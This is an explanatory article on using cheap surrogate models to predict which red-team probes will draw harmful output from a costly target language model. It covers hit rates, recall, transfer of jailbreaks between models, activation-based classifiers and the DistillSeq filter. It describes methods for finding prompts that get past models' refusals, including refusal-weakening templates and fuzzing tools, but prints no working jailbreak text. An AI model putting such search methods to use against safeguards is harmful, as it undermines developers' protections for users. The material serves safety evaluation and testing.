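# Surrogate filtering in red-teaming: predicting which probes will elicit harmful output before running them on a costly model

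## What does it mean to filter red-team probes with a surrogate?

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output, such as abuse of the user, somebody's private data or help with a crime, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before release. The red team, which may be people, other AI models or both, writes inputs meant to draw out such output. Each input is called a probe, and the system being tested the target model. Software can now write hundreds of thousands of probes, but running them all on a large model and judging every answer is expensive, and most of the answers turn out to be harmless.

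A surrogate is a model that is cheaper to run than the target and predicts whether a given probe would make the target produce harmful output. A filter combines these predictions with a rule for choosing which probes to run, such as the top-scoring tenth or all those above a certain score. The probes that pass are run on the target, and the rest are discarded, normally without ever being run.

### The loop and its costs

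A red-team test has three steps. A person or program generates a probe, the target model responds, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the response is harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated all three steps, and automated red-teaming of language models largely descends from it. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough guide to how much computation it needs to run. A language model wrote half a million questions for the chatbot, and a much smaller classifier, with 1.4 billion parameters, checked the replies for offensive content. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, so about 26 of every 27 runs of the large model produced no flagged reply.

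The main expense in red-teaming depends on who does the work. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, reports that seven human experts worked a combined 144 hours, costing about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model. That is roughly $7 per strategy and $52 per success. A filter might have saved the experts some time reading responses, but not writing probes, because it acts only on probes that already exist.

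Automated generation removes most of the human labour, but it can still be expensive. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a red-teaming model at OpenAI with computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. An off-the-shelf language model needs no such training, so the main expense is then in the second and third steps.

The best public prices for those steps come from tests of ability rather than safety, but these involve the same kind of computation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs of AI agents on one leaderboard cost about $40,000, a little under $2 each. Running everything eight times to check whether the results are stable would cost about $320,000. Judging can cost more than running the agents. In one benchmark, each attempt by an agent to reproduce a research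 paper costs about $400, and grading it costs $66 with a cheap judge model or about $830 with an expensive one.

### Where the filter sits

Asking half a million unguided questions is a brute-force way to look for failures. Software engineers have long had a better method, called search-based test generation. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Engineers start with a set of candidate tests, alter some of them to make new ones, keep those that score best on a "fitness function", and repeat the process.

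Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) apply the recipe to language models in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. Each probe starts as a list of features, such as topic, politeness, slang and the amount of misspelling. A language model turns the list into a sentence, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The algorithm favours the probes with the lowest scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process. Each generation has 20 probes, and each search runs for two hours. The search found substantially more failures than random probing in nearly all of their test configurations.

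It also took more than a million tests and 48 days to run, and they left out Anthropic's and Google's commercial models because of the budget. Trying every combination would not have helped, since they calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days at five seconds a test.

The filter screens each probe after it is generated and before it is run. Rejecting a probe takes one prediction by the surrogate instead of a run and a judgement. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on how six small language models responded to earlier prompts to score new prompts without querying any target. In a search, a rejected probe never gets a real score, so it cannot become the parent of later probes. The filter's mistakes can therefore affect which probes the search produces next, as well as which ones it runs.

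### Four numbers

Suppose a generator has produced 1,000 probes. These are the candidate pool. Suppose also, as nobody could know in practice without running them all, that 40 would be hits, meaning that the judge would find the target's output harmful. A filter might sort them like this (the figures are invented):

| | Would be hits | Would not be hits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes; target runs them | 32 | 96 | 128 |
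| Filter rejects; discard pile | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Candidate pool | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the pool that would be hits, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. The hit rate is the share of hits among the probes that are run, 32 of 128, or 25%. Recall is the share of the pool's hits that the filter lets through, 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-pass rate is the share of non-hits that the filter lets through, 96 of 960, or 10%.

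So the filter saves 872 runs and gives up eight hits. Picking 128 probes at random would have found about five.

The four numbers hang together. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-pass rate. Then

hit rate = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When hits are rare, the hit rate depends heavily on *F*. If the base rate falls from 4% to 1% with the same filter, the hit rate drops from 25% to about 7.5%, because the 10% of duds that pass the filter now far outnumber the hits.

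Much of the literature calls the hit rate "attack success rate". *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the percentage of test cases that elicit the target behaviour from the model being tested. Both the numerator and the denominator can vary. The numerator depends on the judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the cruder judging methods of earlier papers, changing the maximum length of the model's reply could change the rate by up to 30%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judging of harm makes safety claims harder to compare.

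The denominator of a hit rate depends on which probes count as run. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, read the responses, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges confirmed 8,648 hits, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts as the denominator. The participants acted as a filter, but only after the target models had responded, so they reduced the amount of judging and not the number of target runs.

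### An idea from the testing of cars

The first people to need surrogates were testing machines in simulators. A simulated test of a driver-assistance system can take a minute or more. Nejati and colleagues cite an industrial satellite model that takes around 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation, so running 300 tests one after another would take more than two weeks. They review four of their own papers, published between 2014 and 2021, that used fast approximations in the search for failures in car controllers, driver-assistance systems and a satellite. Sorokin, who leads the language-model study above, also worked on the review.

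The review sorts 14 techniques by how they use the surrogate. In seven, the surrogate replaces the real system during the search, and the real system checks only the final tests. In three, the surrogate discards poor candidates and the real system scores the rest. The remaining four use an ensemble of several surrogates that each score the same candidate. The search accepts the prediction if their scores are close and runs the test on the real system if they differ drastically.

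Strictly speaking, a red-team filter is a surrogate that discards tests, the least common kind in that sample. A surrogate that replaces the system can misdirect an entire search, but the final check exposes its false alarms. With a filter, every test that is kept gets a true score, but the good tests it discarded go unnoticed. Using an ensemble of surrogates is an attempt to reserve real runs for tests where the predictions are uncertain. This works only to the extent that the surrogates disagree when they are wrong, and several models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

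Of the 14 techniques, twelve kept improving their surrogates with new results during the search, and two used surrogates that engineers had designed by hand. Red-teaming methods for language models include both filters trained once in advance, as in DistillSeq, and filters that learn during the search, as in Bayesian red teaming.

To test whether a surrogate helps find more failures, Nejati and colleagues revisited one of their own methods, NSGAII-DT, from 2018. Two researchers who had not worked on the original applied it to a different car system. The method fits a decision tree, in effect a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to the simulations run so far. It uses the tree to identify regions where dangerous scenarios cluster, concentrates the search there for a while, and then fits a new tree. The baseline was the same kind of evolutionary search without the tree.

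The original study tested an emergency brake with a pedestrian crossing the street. The search with the tree found 731 distinct critical scenarios, 1.8 times the 411 found without it in the same time. The replication tested an automated parking system with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Again given equal time, the search found 1,733 with the tree and 639 without it, or 2.7 times as many.

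The tree's advantage on the other measures held up less well. Spread measures how well the results range over the possible trade-offs between the search's objectives (here, coming close to the pedestrian and going fast). The tree had a considerable lead on Spread in the original study and almost none in the replication. Nejati and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Spread can mislead when the sets of results differ in size. They have more trust in hypervolume, the size of the space that the results cover, but the tree's lead on that measure had also disappeared by the end of the replication's 300 minutes.

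Even in the good result, two scenarios counted as "distinct" if they differed in at least one input value, so the same crash could count as a new discovery if the pedestrian moved slightly. The tree steered the search toward promising regions, but the simulator still ran the candidates found there. The results from the two different systems are evidence that a surrogate can guide a search toward failures. They are weaker evidence that the search finds more *kinds* of failure, and they do not test what happens when a filter discards candidates without running them.

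A newer family of surrogates for simulator testing learns from records of an AI agent's training. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes one such tool, INDAGO, which predicts the probability of failure from a test's set-up without running the simulation. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how the test would unfold, step by step, before scoring it. With the same number of real simulator runs, their best combinations of surrogate and search found 29% more new failures than the strongest rival methods on a parking agent, 22% more on a walking humanoid and 79% more on a self-driving car.

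Failures were also rare for the parking agent, which failed in 2.6% of the recorded episodes. When Xu and colleagues re-ran recorded set-ups with the fully trained agent, it failed in 1.4% of them.

### Discovery and estimation

All of these comparisons count failures found. That is the right score for discovery, where the aim is to find many varied failures so that somebody can fix their causes. The aim of estimation is instead to measure the rate at which the target fails over a stated population of probes.

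A chatbot's measured failure rate can vary widely with the source of the questions. Perez and colleagues found that questions from their plain question-writing model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When they trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. The chatbot was the same in both cases, but the questions had changed, and 78% of them now contained one particular word.

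The same applies to the competition data. Hit rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust, but participants chose where to focus, and a few skilled ones probably had a disproportionate influence. This isn't a problem for discovery, since skilled people should go where the weaknesses are, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret as properties of the models. Dziemian and colleagues say that their results do not represent the frequency of attacks in the real world.

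Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of a system's safety. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), they conclude that red-teaming rarely meets the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

Finding nothing is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. Even if 300 probes drawn at random from a pool produce no hit, the base rate could still be close to 1%, since a pool with that rate would give a clean result about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes a random draw. If the probes were chosen some other way, 300 clean runs provide little evidence about the pool as a whole.

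Discovery has a tension of its own, between more hits and more varied ones. Sorokin and colleagues compared a search that simply hunts for failures with versions that also reward a probe for being unlike the failures already found. The versions that sought variety found fewer failures but reached more types of failure on all five systems they tested. (That is coverage in one of its three senses, the share of known failure types that the testing has reached.)

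Like a plain search for hits, a filter can narrow the range of failures a team finds. In the invented pool above, 32 hits from 128 runs is an excellent result for a team looking for things to fix, provided that the eight hits the filter discarded resemble the 32 it kept. If those eight are the only examples of their type, the team misses that type entirely and has no way of noticing.

The hit rate in the 128 filtered runs is 25%, which overestimates the base rate of 4% more than sixfold. Dividing the 32 hits by all 1,000 probes gives 3.2%, which is too low because it treats the whole discard pile as harmless. The correct figure is 3.2% divided by the recall. The team can't calculate the recall from the 128 results, however carefully it judges them, because recall also depends on the eight hits in the discard pile that nobody ran. To estimate it, the team has to run at least part of that pile.

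## What lets a cheap model predict which probes will succeed?

A surrogate can predict which probes will succeed only if success correlates with something that takes little compute to observe. Researchers have tried four such signals: the wording and meaning of the probe, its similarity to probes known to succeed, the answers of a smaller or related model, and the target's internal activity while it processes the probe. These signals differ in how much access to the target they require and in which steps take the most work.

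| Signal | Access to the target | Cost for each candidate probe | Cost of setting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and meaning | Its answers to a sample of probes | Counting features of the text, or computing an embedding | Running and judging the sample, then training a small model |
| Closeness to known hits | Its answers to a sample of probes | An embedding and a comparison with stored probes | Running and judging the sample |
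| Another model's answers | None, except to check that the two models fail alike | At least one run of the other model and one judgement | Finding a suitable model |
| The target's activations | Its internal states | The target processes the probe but writes little or no answer | Collecting labelled prompts and training a small classifier |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Other methods rely on wording. For example, Bayesian red teaming uses a score for how offensive the probe itself sounds, and DistillSeq uses a distilled classifier.

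### Hits as probabilities

None of the four signals can predict a probe's result with certainty, because language models pick their words partly at random. The same probe can draw a refusal on one run and harmful output on the next, so each probe has a probability *p* of eliciting harmful output on any single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of *n* runs produces harmful output is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

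If a probe has a *p* of 1%, the chance of five clean runs is 0.99⁵, or 95%, so a red team that tries it five times will almost always record it as safe. The chance of 150 clean runs is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, so a team that runs the same probe on the same target 150 times will probably see it succeed at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) puts the chance of at least one success at about 60% for 90 attempts, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* puts it at 98% for 392 attempts, the number used in one published attack.

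This limits how well any surrogate can predict hits. The earlier example of 1,000 probes and 40 hits treated each probe as either a hit or a non-hit. Suppose instead that 100 of the probes have a *p* of 30% and the other 900 have a *p* of about 1.1%. Running every probe once would still produce 40 hits on average, 30 from the small group and 10 from the large one. If only 100 probes could be run, a surrogate that estimated every *p* exactly would pass the small group and find 30 of the 40 hits on average, a recall of 75%. No surrogate could do better on average with 100 runs, because the other ten hits are spread at random through the large group. If all 1,000 probes had a *p* of 4%, even exact estimates wouldn't help, because any 100 probes would produce as many hits on average as any other 100.

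How well a filter can predict hits therefore depends on how much *p* varies from probe to probe. At a temperature near zero, where the model's output has almost no randomness, nearly every probe would have a *p* close to 0 or 1, and the ceiling on prediction accuracy would almost disappear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that, across 100 harmful prompts, raising the temperature spread the probabilities much more widely, while the average stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings. Two teams testing the same model at different temperatures could therefore report the same hit rate but differ considerably in how well they could predict its hits.

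The randomness also affects the surrogate's training data. A team that labels each training probe from one run saves money but gets some labels wrong by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a prompt on a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Agreement rises to 95% with three answers and to 98% with ten or more.

### The hidden-failure study

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides the most direct test of the first two signals. The study ran two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark built around risk categories from regulations and policies. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times, for a total of almost 1.8 million answers. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer contained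 harmful material or failed to properly refuse a harmful task.

For Qwen, the share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in the short run (7.50%) and the long one (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

Five answers to each of 5,694 prompts give 28,470 answers, plenty to estimate an average, but five per prompt is far too few to show which prompts have a small chance of failing.

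The same figures show how unevenly the risk is spread. Of the prompts, 14% failed within five answers and 27% within 150. If every prompt had Qwen's average *p* of 7.5%, about a third would have failed within five answers and practically all within 150, so most prompts must have a *p* well below the average, and a minority well above it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this kind of spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Under that model, the chance that a request produces no failure in *n* attempts shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −α, where α is a parameter of the curve, instead of dropping exponentially. Repeating the same few requests therefore brings diminishing returns, because many of those that haven't failed yet have a *p* close to zero.

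Broadwater and Broadwater then asked whether a surrogate could pick out hidden failures, the prompts that had passed on five answers but would fail at least once later. For Qwen, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five times were hidden failures (16.0%). For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 were (3.8%).

The surrogate was a set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs were a 1,024-number embedding of the prompt and 35 simple statistics of the text, such as length, punctuation and readability. It was trained only on the five-answer results. Broadwater and Broadwater divided the prompts into five groups, keeping all prompts with the same intent together, and scored each group with a surrogate trained on the other four. This was to keep the surrogate from doing well by recognising near-copies of its training prompts.

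The top-ranked 10% of Qwen's clean prompts (493 prompts) contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%. A random 10% would contain about 79. For Gemma, the top 561 prompts contained 40 of the 214 hidden failures, or 18.7%. Each follow-up took 150 answers, so testing Qwen's top 10% took about 370 answers per hidden failure found, compared with about 935 for a random 10%.

Several much simpler rules performed nearly as well. The table gives the number of hidden failures in the top 10% as a multiple of the number expected from a random choice.

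| Ranking rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, embedding and text statistics | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Decision trees, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Decision trees, text statistics only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Average similarity to the five closest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text statistics | 1.63 | 1.54 |
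| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The two rules based on closeness need only embeddings and a list of prompts that have already failed, not a trained predictor. Both beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method that had far more information to work with, which makes sense if failures cluster by topic or phrasing. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between the methods were more than luck, so the order of the top few rows means little. The difference between the two models is more striking, because it shows that a feature that predicts hits on one target can be useless on another. Text statistics alone nearly matched the best result for Qwen but were almost useless for Gemma, while picking the longest prompts helped with Gemma and did worse than chance with Qwen.

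The signal is real, with a 95% confidence interval for the main result of 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, although these intervals don't account for uncertainty from training the surrogate. But a team that followed up only on the top 10% would still have missed about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures (589 of 790).

This is partly because there were more hidden failures than places in the top 10%, so even a perfect ranking could have found only 62% of them. For Gemma, the top 10% had more than twice as many places as the 214 hidden failures needed, but the ranking still missed 81% of them. Some of these prompts probably had a tiny *p* and happened to produce one failure in 150 answers, which no surrogate could predict. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not prove that a prompt is safe.

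The judge is another weak point. One of the two authors scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The author counted 81% of the answers the judge flagged as failures, and the judge caught 76% of the failures the author found. One flagged answer in 150 can be enough to count a prompt as a hidden failure, so if the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, at random, about 14% of safe prompts would be counted. Gemma's total of 3.8% is too low for random errors at that rate, but Qwen's 16% is not. Judges are also likely to make repeated mistakes on the same kinds of prompt. A surrogate can learn that pattern too, and some of its success would then come from predicting the judge's mistakes.

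A smaller test used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and extended five answers from Qwen to 25. By the same kind of judgement, the top 10% contained three of 21 hidden failures when Qwen had no safety instructions, and one of two when it had them. The direction is the same, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

### Another model's answers

Text features describe the probe but not how a language model responds to it. The obvious way to include the response is to run the probe on a cheaper model. This works if the cheaper model and the costly one fail on the same probes.

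Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how often that holds. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 adversarial inputs ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. For each pair of models, they used an input's average score on one model to predict whether at least one of the other model's ten answers would score 0.5 or higher.

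They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text. They took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's internal representation, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Whenever two models were very similar by this measure, harmful output from one predicted harmful output from the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also predicted each other well, but others did not. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, similarity and predictability were more strongly correlated.

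A red team could therefore choose its surrogate using only harmless prompts, before running any probes. But the similarity measure requires the internal states of both models, and the maker of a commercial model rarely shares them. An outside team would instead have to run a sample of probes on both models and compare the results.

Averaging ten answers can also cancel the saving from using a smaller model. Ten answers from a 7-billion-parameter model take roughly as much compute as one from a 70-billion-parameter model, and all ten need judging. A single answer takes less compute but is noisier, for the same reasons that a single answer from the target is noisy.

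A prompt that draws a harmful answer from one model may draw a less harmful one from another. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) ran a search against Llama 3.1 8B, kept the 437 distinct prompts that had drawn its most toxic answers, and ran each prompt once on six other models. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.342 for the original model and between 0.158 and 0.240 for the others. The average fell by 30% on one model and by 39% to 54% on the other five, which Shelar and Desell describe as a fall of roughly half on most models.

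Some of that fall would probably have occurred even if the prompts had been run again on Llama 3.1 8B itself. The search had scored each prompt on a single answer and kept the highest scorers, so their original scores were partly luck.

In *ToxSearch*, model family was a poor guide to how well prompts transferred. Toxicity held up best on Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, neither of which comes from Llama's developer, although the paper's conclusion places the strongest transfer within the Llama family. The two Llama 3.2 models refused or gave some other invalid answer on 43.9% and 25.6% of the prompts, compared with at most 1.1% for each of the four models from other families. Models with the same name and a similar design can have had different safety training. These results fit the finding of Angell and colleagues only if transfer depends on measured similarity rather than family name.

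A filter can still work when average toxicity drops. If toxicity fell by half on every prompt, the order of the prompts would stay the same, and a rule such as "run the top tenth" uses only the order. Shelar and Desell transferred only the prompts that had done best on Llama 3.1 8B, so their experiment can't show whether prompts that did badly on it would also do badly on other models. A filter that discards such prompts depends on this being true.

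### The target's own activations

A team with access to the target's internals can avoid the problem of transfer altogether by training a small classifier to make predictions from the target's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The classifier uses the activations from just before the answer, so the target can stop there and avoid most of the computation. Researchers usually call such a classifier a "probe", but in red-teaming the word also means a test input.

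The classifier itself takes very little compute to run. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one with 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of the 8-billion-parameter model it works with. But the target still has to process every candidate, so the compute needed for filtering grows with the size of the target, which isn't the case with a text-based surrogate.

In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) used activations to score probes before the target had written anything. They collected thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and looked for neurons, single units of the network, whose activity was consistently higher for the harmful ones. To exclude neurons selected by chance, they repeated the selection on 100 random subsets of the data and kept the neurons selected in at least 60. A simple classifier turned the activity of these neurons into an alarm score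 between 0 and 1. Setup took about 18.5 minutes on average.

Xu, Roslan and colleagues tested the alarm score on five models with 4,000 harmful requests, each worded to get past the model's refusals. Between 0.35% and 38.75% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. On all five models, successful requests had lower average alarm scores than failed ones. For DeepSeek-R1-14B, the averages were 0.557 and 0.937. Three of the models had enough successes to sort the requests into ten groups by alarm score. The success rate rose almost steadily as the score fell, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. These correlations are based on group averages, which smooth out the luck of individual runs, so they overstate how well the score predicts the result of a single request.

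The hits tended to have alarm scores in the middle of the range. Ordinary harmless requests scored close to 0 and openly harmful ones, which the target would usually refuse, scored close to 1, so a higher score did not always mean a more likely hit. When Xu, Roslan and colleagues looked for scores in the middle range, they caught an average of 87.9% of the hits across the same three models, with a false-positive rate of 5%. For a filter, these would be the recall and the false-pass rate.

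The test behind those excellent numbers was easier than a red team's real task. About half of the test prompts were plain requests, harmless or openly harmful, that are easy to tell apart from hits. A red team's candidate pool would be mostly serious attempts. If every false pass in the test came from a failed attempt, the false-pass rate among failed attempts would be between 11% and 13%.

Hits are also much rarer on some targets than on others. A filter with 88% recall and a 5% false-pass rate would have a hit rate of about 74% on DeepSeek-R1-14B, where 14.2% of the requests succeeded, but only about 6% on GPT-OSS-20B, where 14 requests (0.35%) succeeded.

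Predictions improve somewhat once the target has produced the first token of its answer. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations just after that token to predict whether the full answer would be harmful. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts from five safety benchmarks. Activations from before the first token gave less accurate predictions. General-purpose safety models did poorly when they had only the prompt, since a safety-trained target refuses many harmful requests and gives harmful answers to some that look harmless. This is consistent with the hidden-failure study, where the surrogate learned from the target's own failures rather than from a general idea of what a harmful request looks like.

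Accuracy can be misleading when few probes succeed. On one benchmark with Qwen3 8B, ForeSight and an ordinary text classifier were both 98.9% accurate. On F1, a measure that penalises a classifier for ignoring the rarer class, ForeSight scored 83 out of 100 and the text classifier 50. These figures are consistent with a test set of 94 prompts with one hit, where ForeSight caught the hit but raised one false alarm, and the text classifier labelled every prompt harmless. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts from activations whether a model will refuse, with 89% accuracy, but refusals made up about half of that data. In a pool where 4% of probes are hits, predicting "no hit" every time would be 96% accurate.

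Activation classifiers are also less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested ForeSight on the same benchmark, its F1 on Llama 3.1 8B was between 64 and 79. When they tested it on the other four benchmarks instead, its average F1 fell to between 42 and 59, though it still did better than the other trained methods in the comparison. A red team that changes its generator can expect a similar drop, because the new candidates will differ from those in the training data.

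Changing the target model may be less of a problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested classifiers for harmful requests in four model families. Without retraining, a classifier trained on the base model ranked prompts about as well on two successors, one tuned for chat and one for reasoning. The cut-off score for calling a prompt harmful did not carry over from one dataset to another, and on an independent set of prompts the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A team that reuses such a classifier would need to set a new cut-off or run a fixed share of the probes, starting with the highest-ranked.

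### Predicting a whole model from a few probes

A related task is to predict how often a new model will fail overall, rather than which probes will succeed on a given target. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, using only the models' answers.

One study used embeddings of 79 models' answers to 2,622 probes to place the models on a map, with models that gave similar answers close together. A new model's answers to a handful of probes determine its position on the map, and the known hit rates of the other models then help to predict its own. The final prediction combines this estimate with a direct count of hits among the new model's answers.

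Helm and colleagues split the models 200 times into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and tried to identify the most susceptible quarter. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. It rose from 0.84 with ten probes to 0.94 with 50.

With 50 probes, however, counting the new model's hits works almost as well, and the count supplies 84% of the combined prediction. The map helps most when there are very few probes. With one probe, the count supplies only 17% of the combined prediction, and with five, the map alone scores 0.67 while the count alone scores 0.59. The method also requires someone to have already run all 2,622 probes on dozens of other models.

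Much of the evidence rests on a crude judge, which counted an answer as a hit if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A language-model judge, applied to 493 of the probes, ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.87). Harmless probes placed the models on the map about as usefully as a typical category of harmful probes did, so the map seems to capture a model's general manner of answering. That helps in deciding which models to test first, but not in choosing which probes to run on them.

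Helm and colleagues repeated the exercise with one small model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The share of probes that succeeded ranged from 22% to 80% across the prompts. A surrogate trained on a target's past answers may therefore go out of date when the developer rewrites the system prompt, even if the model stays the same.

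## How does a filter trained once in advance work?

The simplest filter is trained on one batch of results and then stays fixed. The team runs a few thousand probes on the target, trains a surrogate on the results, and uses it to screen every later candidate. *DistillSeq* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-13B. Those models are now outdated, but the paper is a good one for learning to read such results because it describes every step and compares nine generators of probes with and without the filter.

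### DistillSeq step by step

DistillSeq takes its name from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Its student learns only to predict whether a given prompt will draw a toxic answer from the teacher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed models, so the student had to learn this from their answers rather than their internal states.

Yang and colleagues began with 4,000 prompts. Each prompt placed a sentence from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, inside one of six popular templates meant to weaken a model's refusals. GPT-3.5 answered every prompt ten times. Perspective API, an online tool, scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and any answer above 0.7 counted as toxic. A prompt was a hit if more than six of its ten answers were toxic. Yang and colleagues chose the prompts so that exactly half were hits.

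These choices limit what the filter can find. Perspective API measures toxic language, so a polite answer that helped with a crime could count as harmless. The ten-run rule is also strict. A prompt with a 50% chance of drawing a toxic answer on each run would fall short of seven toxic answers about 83% of the time, and the surrogate would then learn to classify it as ineffective.

Next, Yang and colleagues trained a small text classifier on the labels, trying BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ERNIE. These are language models from 2018 to 2020 that sort text into categories instead of writing it. The classifier reads only the sentence, without the template. Before training, the four models' predictions matched the labels about half the time. After training, they matched on 92% to 94% of 1,000 new prompts, with DeBERTa highest.

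Agreement was much lower in a more realistic test, in which Yang and colleagues took 1,000 random sentences from the same collection and labelled them directly from GPT-3.5's responses, without the ten-run rule. Classifiers trained on 4,000 prompts agreed with these labels only about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the target's answers. Agreement was also lower on sentences from a different collection. Adding training data helped less as the training set grew. The first 2,000 prompts raised agreement by 28 percentage points, while going from 8,000 to 10,000 raised it by less than two. Yang and colleagues settled on 4,000, and they claim that testing with the filter costs about a fifth as much as testing without it.

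Once the surrogate is trained, a generator writes new candidate probes, and the surrogate classifies each one as likely or unlikely to elicit harmful output. The target model runs only the likely ones, and Perspective API evaluates its answers. The surrogate is not retrained on these results.

### Nine generators, with and without the filter

Yang and colleagues then tested the DeBERTa filter on candidates from nine generators. Two were simple baselines that changed words in existing sentences, one at random and the other with TextFooler, which substitutes words of similar meaning. Two were DistillSeq's own generators, one that recombined phrases from different sentences and a language model tuned to write new sentences. The other five were the published tools JailbreakingLLMs, GPTFuzzer, FuzzLLM, MasterKey and HouYi.

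The filter raised the hit rate for every generator on every target. The average hit rate across the four targets rose from 1.48% to 40.35% for random word replacement, and from 32.00% to 58.25% for DistillSeq's language-model generator. The paper's headline figure is an average rise of 93% for its own two generators.

The first of those hit rates rose 27-fold and the second less than doubled, although the surrogate was of the same kind. A rate that starts at 32% can't rise 27-fold, because it can't go above 100%. A filter looks better in multiples when hits are rare and in percentage points when they are fairly common. Comparing filters fairly requires a measure that depends less directly on the starting rate.

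### Reading the figures as odds

Odds provide one. The odds of a hit are the number of hits divided by the number of non-hits, so a base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A filter with recall *R* and false-pass rate *F* multiplies the top of that fraction by *R* and the bottom by *F*:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (*R* / *F*).

This is the earlier formula for the hit rate, rearranged. In the invented pool of 1,000 probes, the odds rose eightfold, from 40:960 to 32:96, which matches the recall of 80% divided by the false-pass rate of 10%. Medical statisticians call this ratio the "positive likelihood ratio" and use it to describe diagnostic tests.

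A filter with a ratio of 3 would raise a base rate from 1% to 2.9%, or from 32% to 58.5%. The second increase is almost exactly the one seen with DistillSeq's language-model generator.

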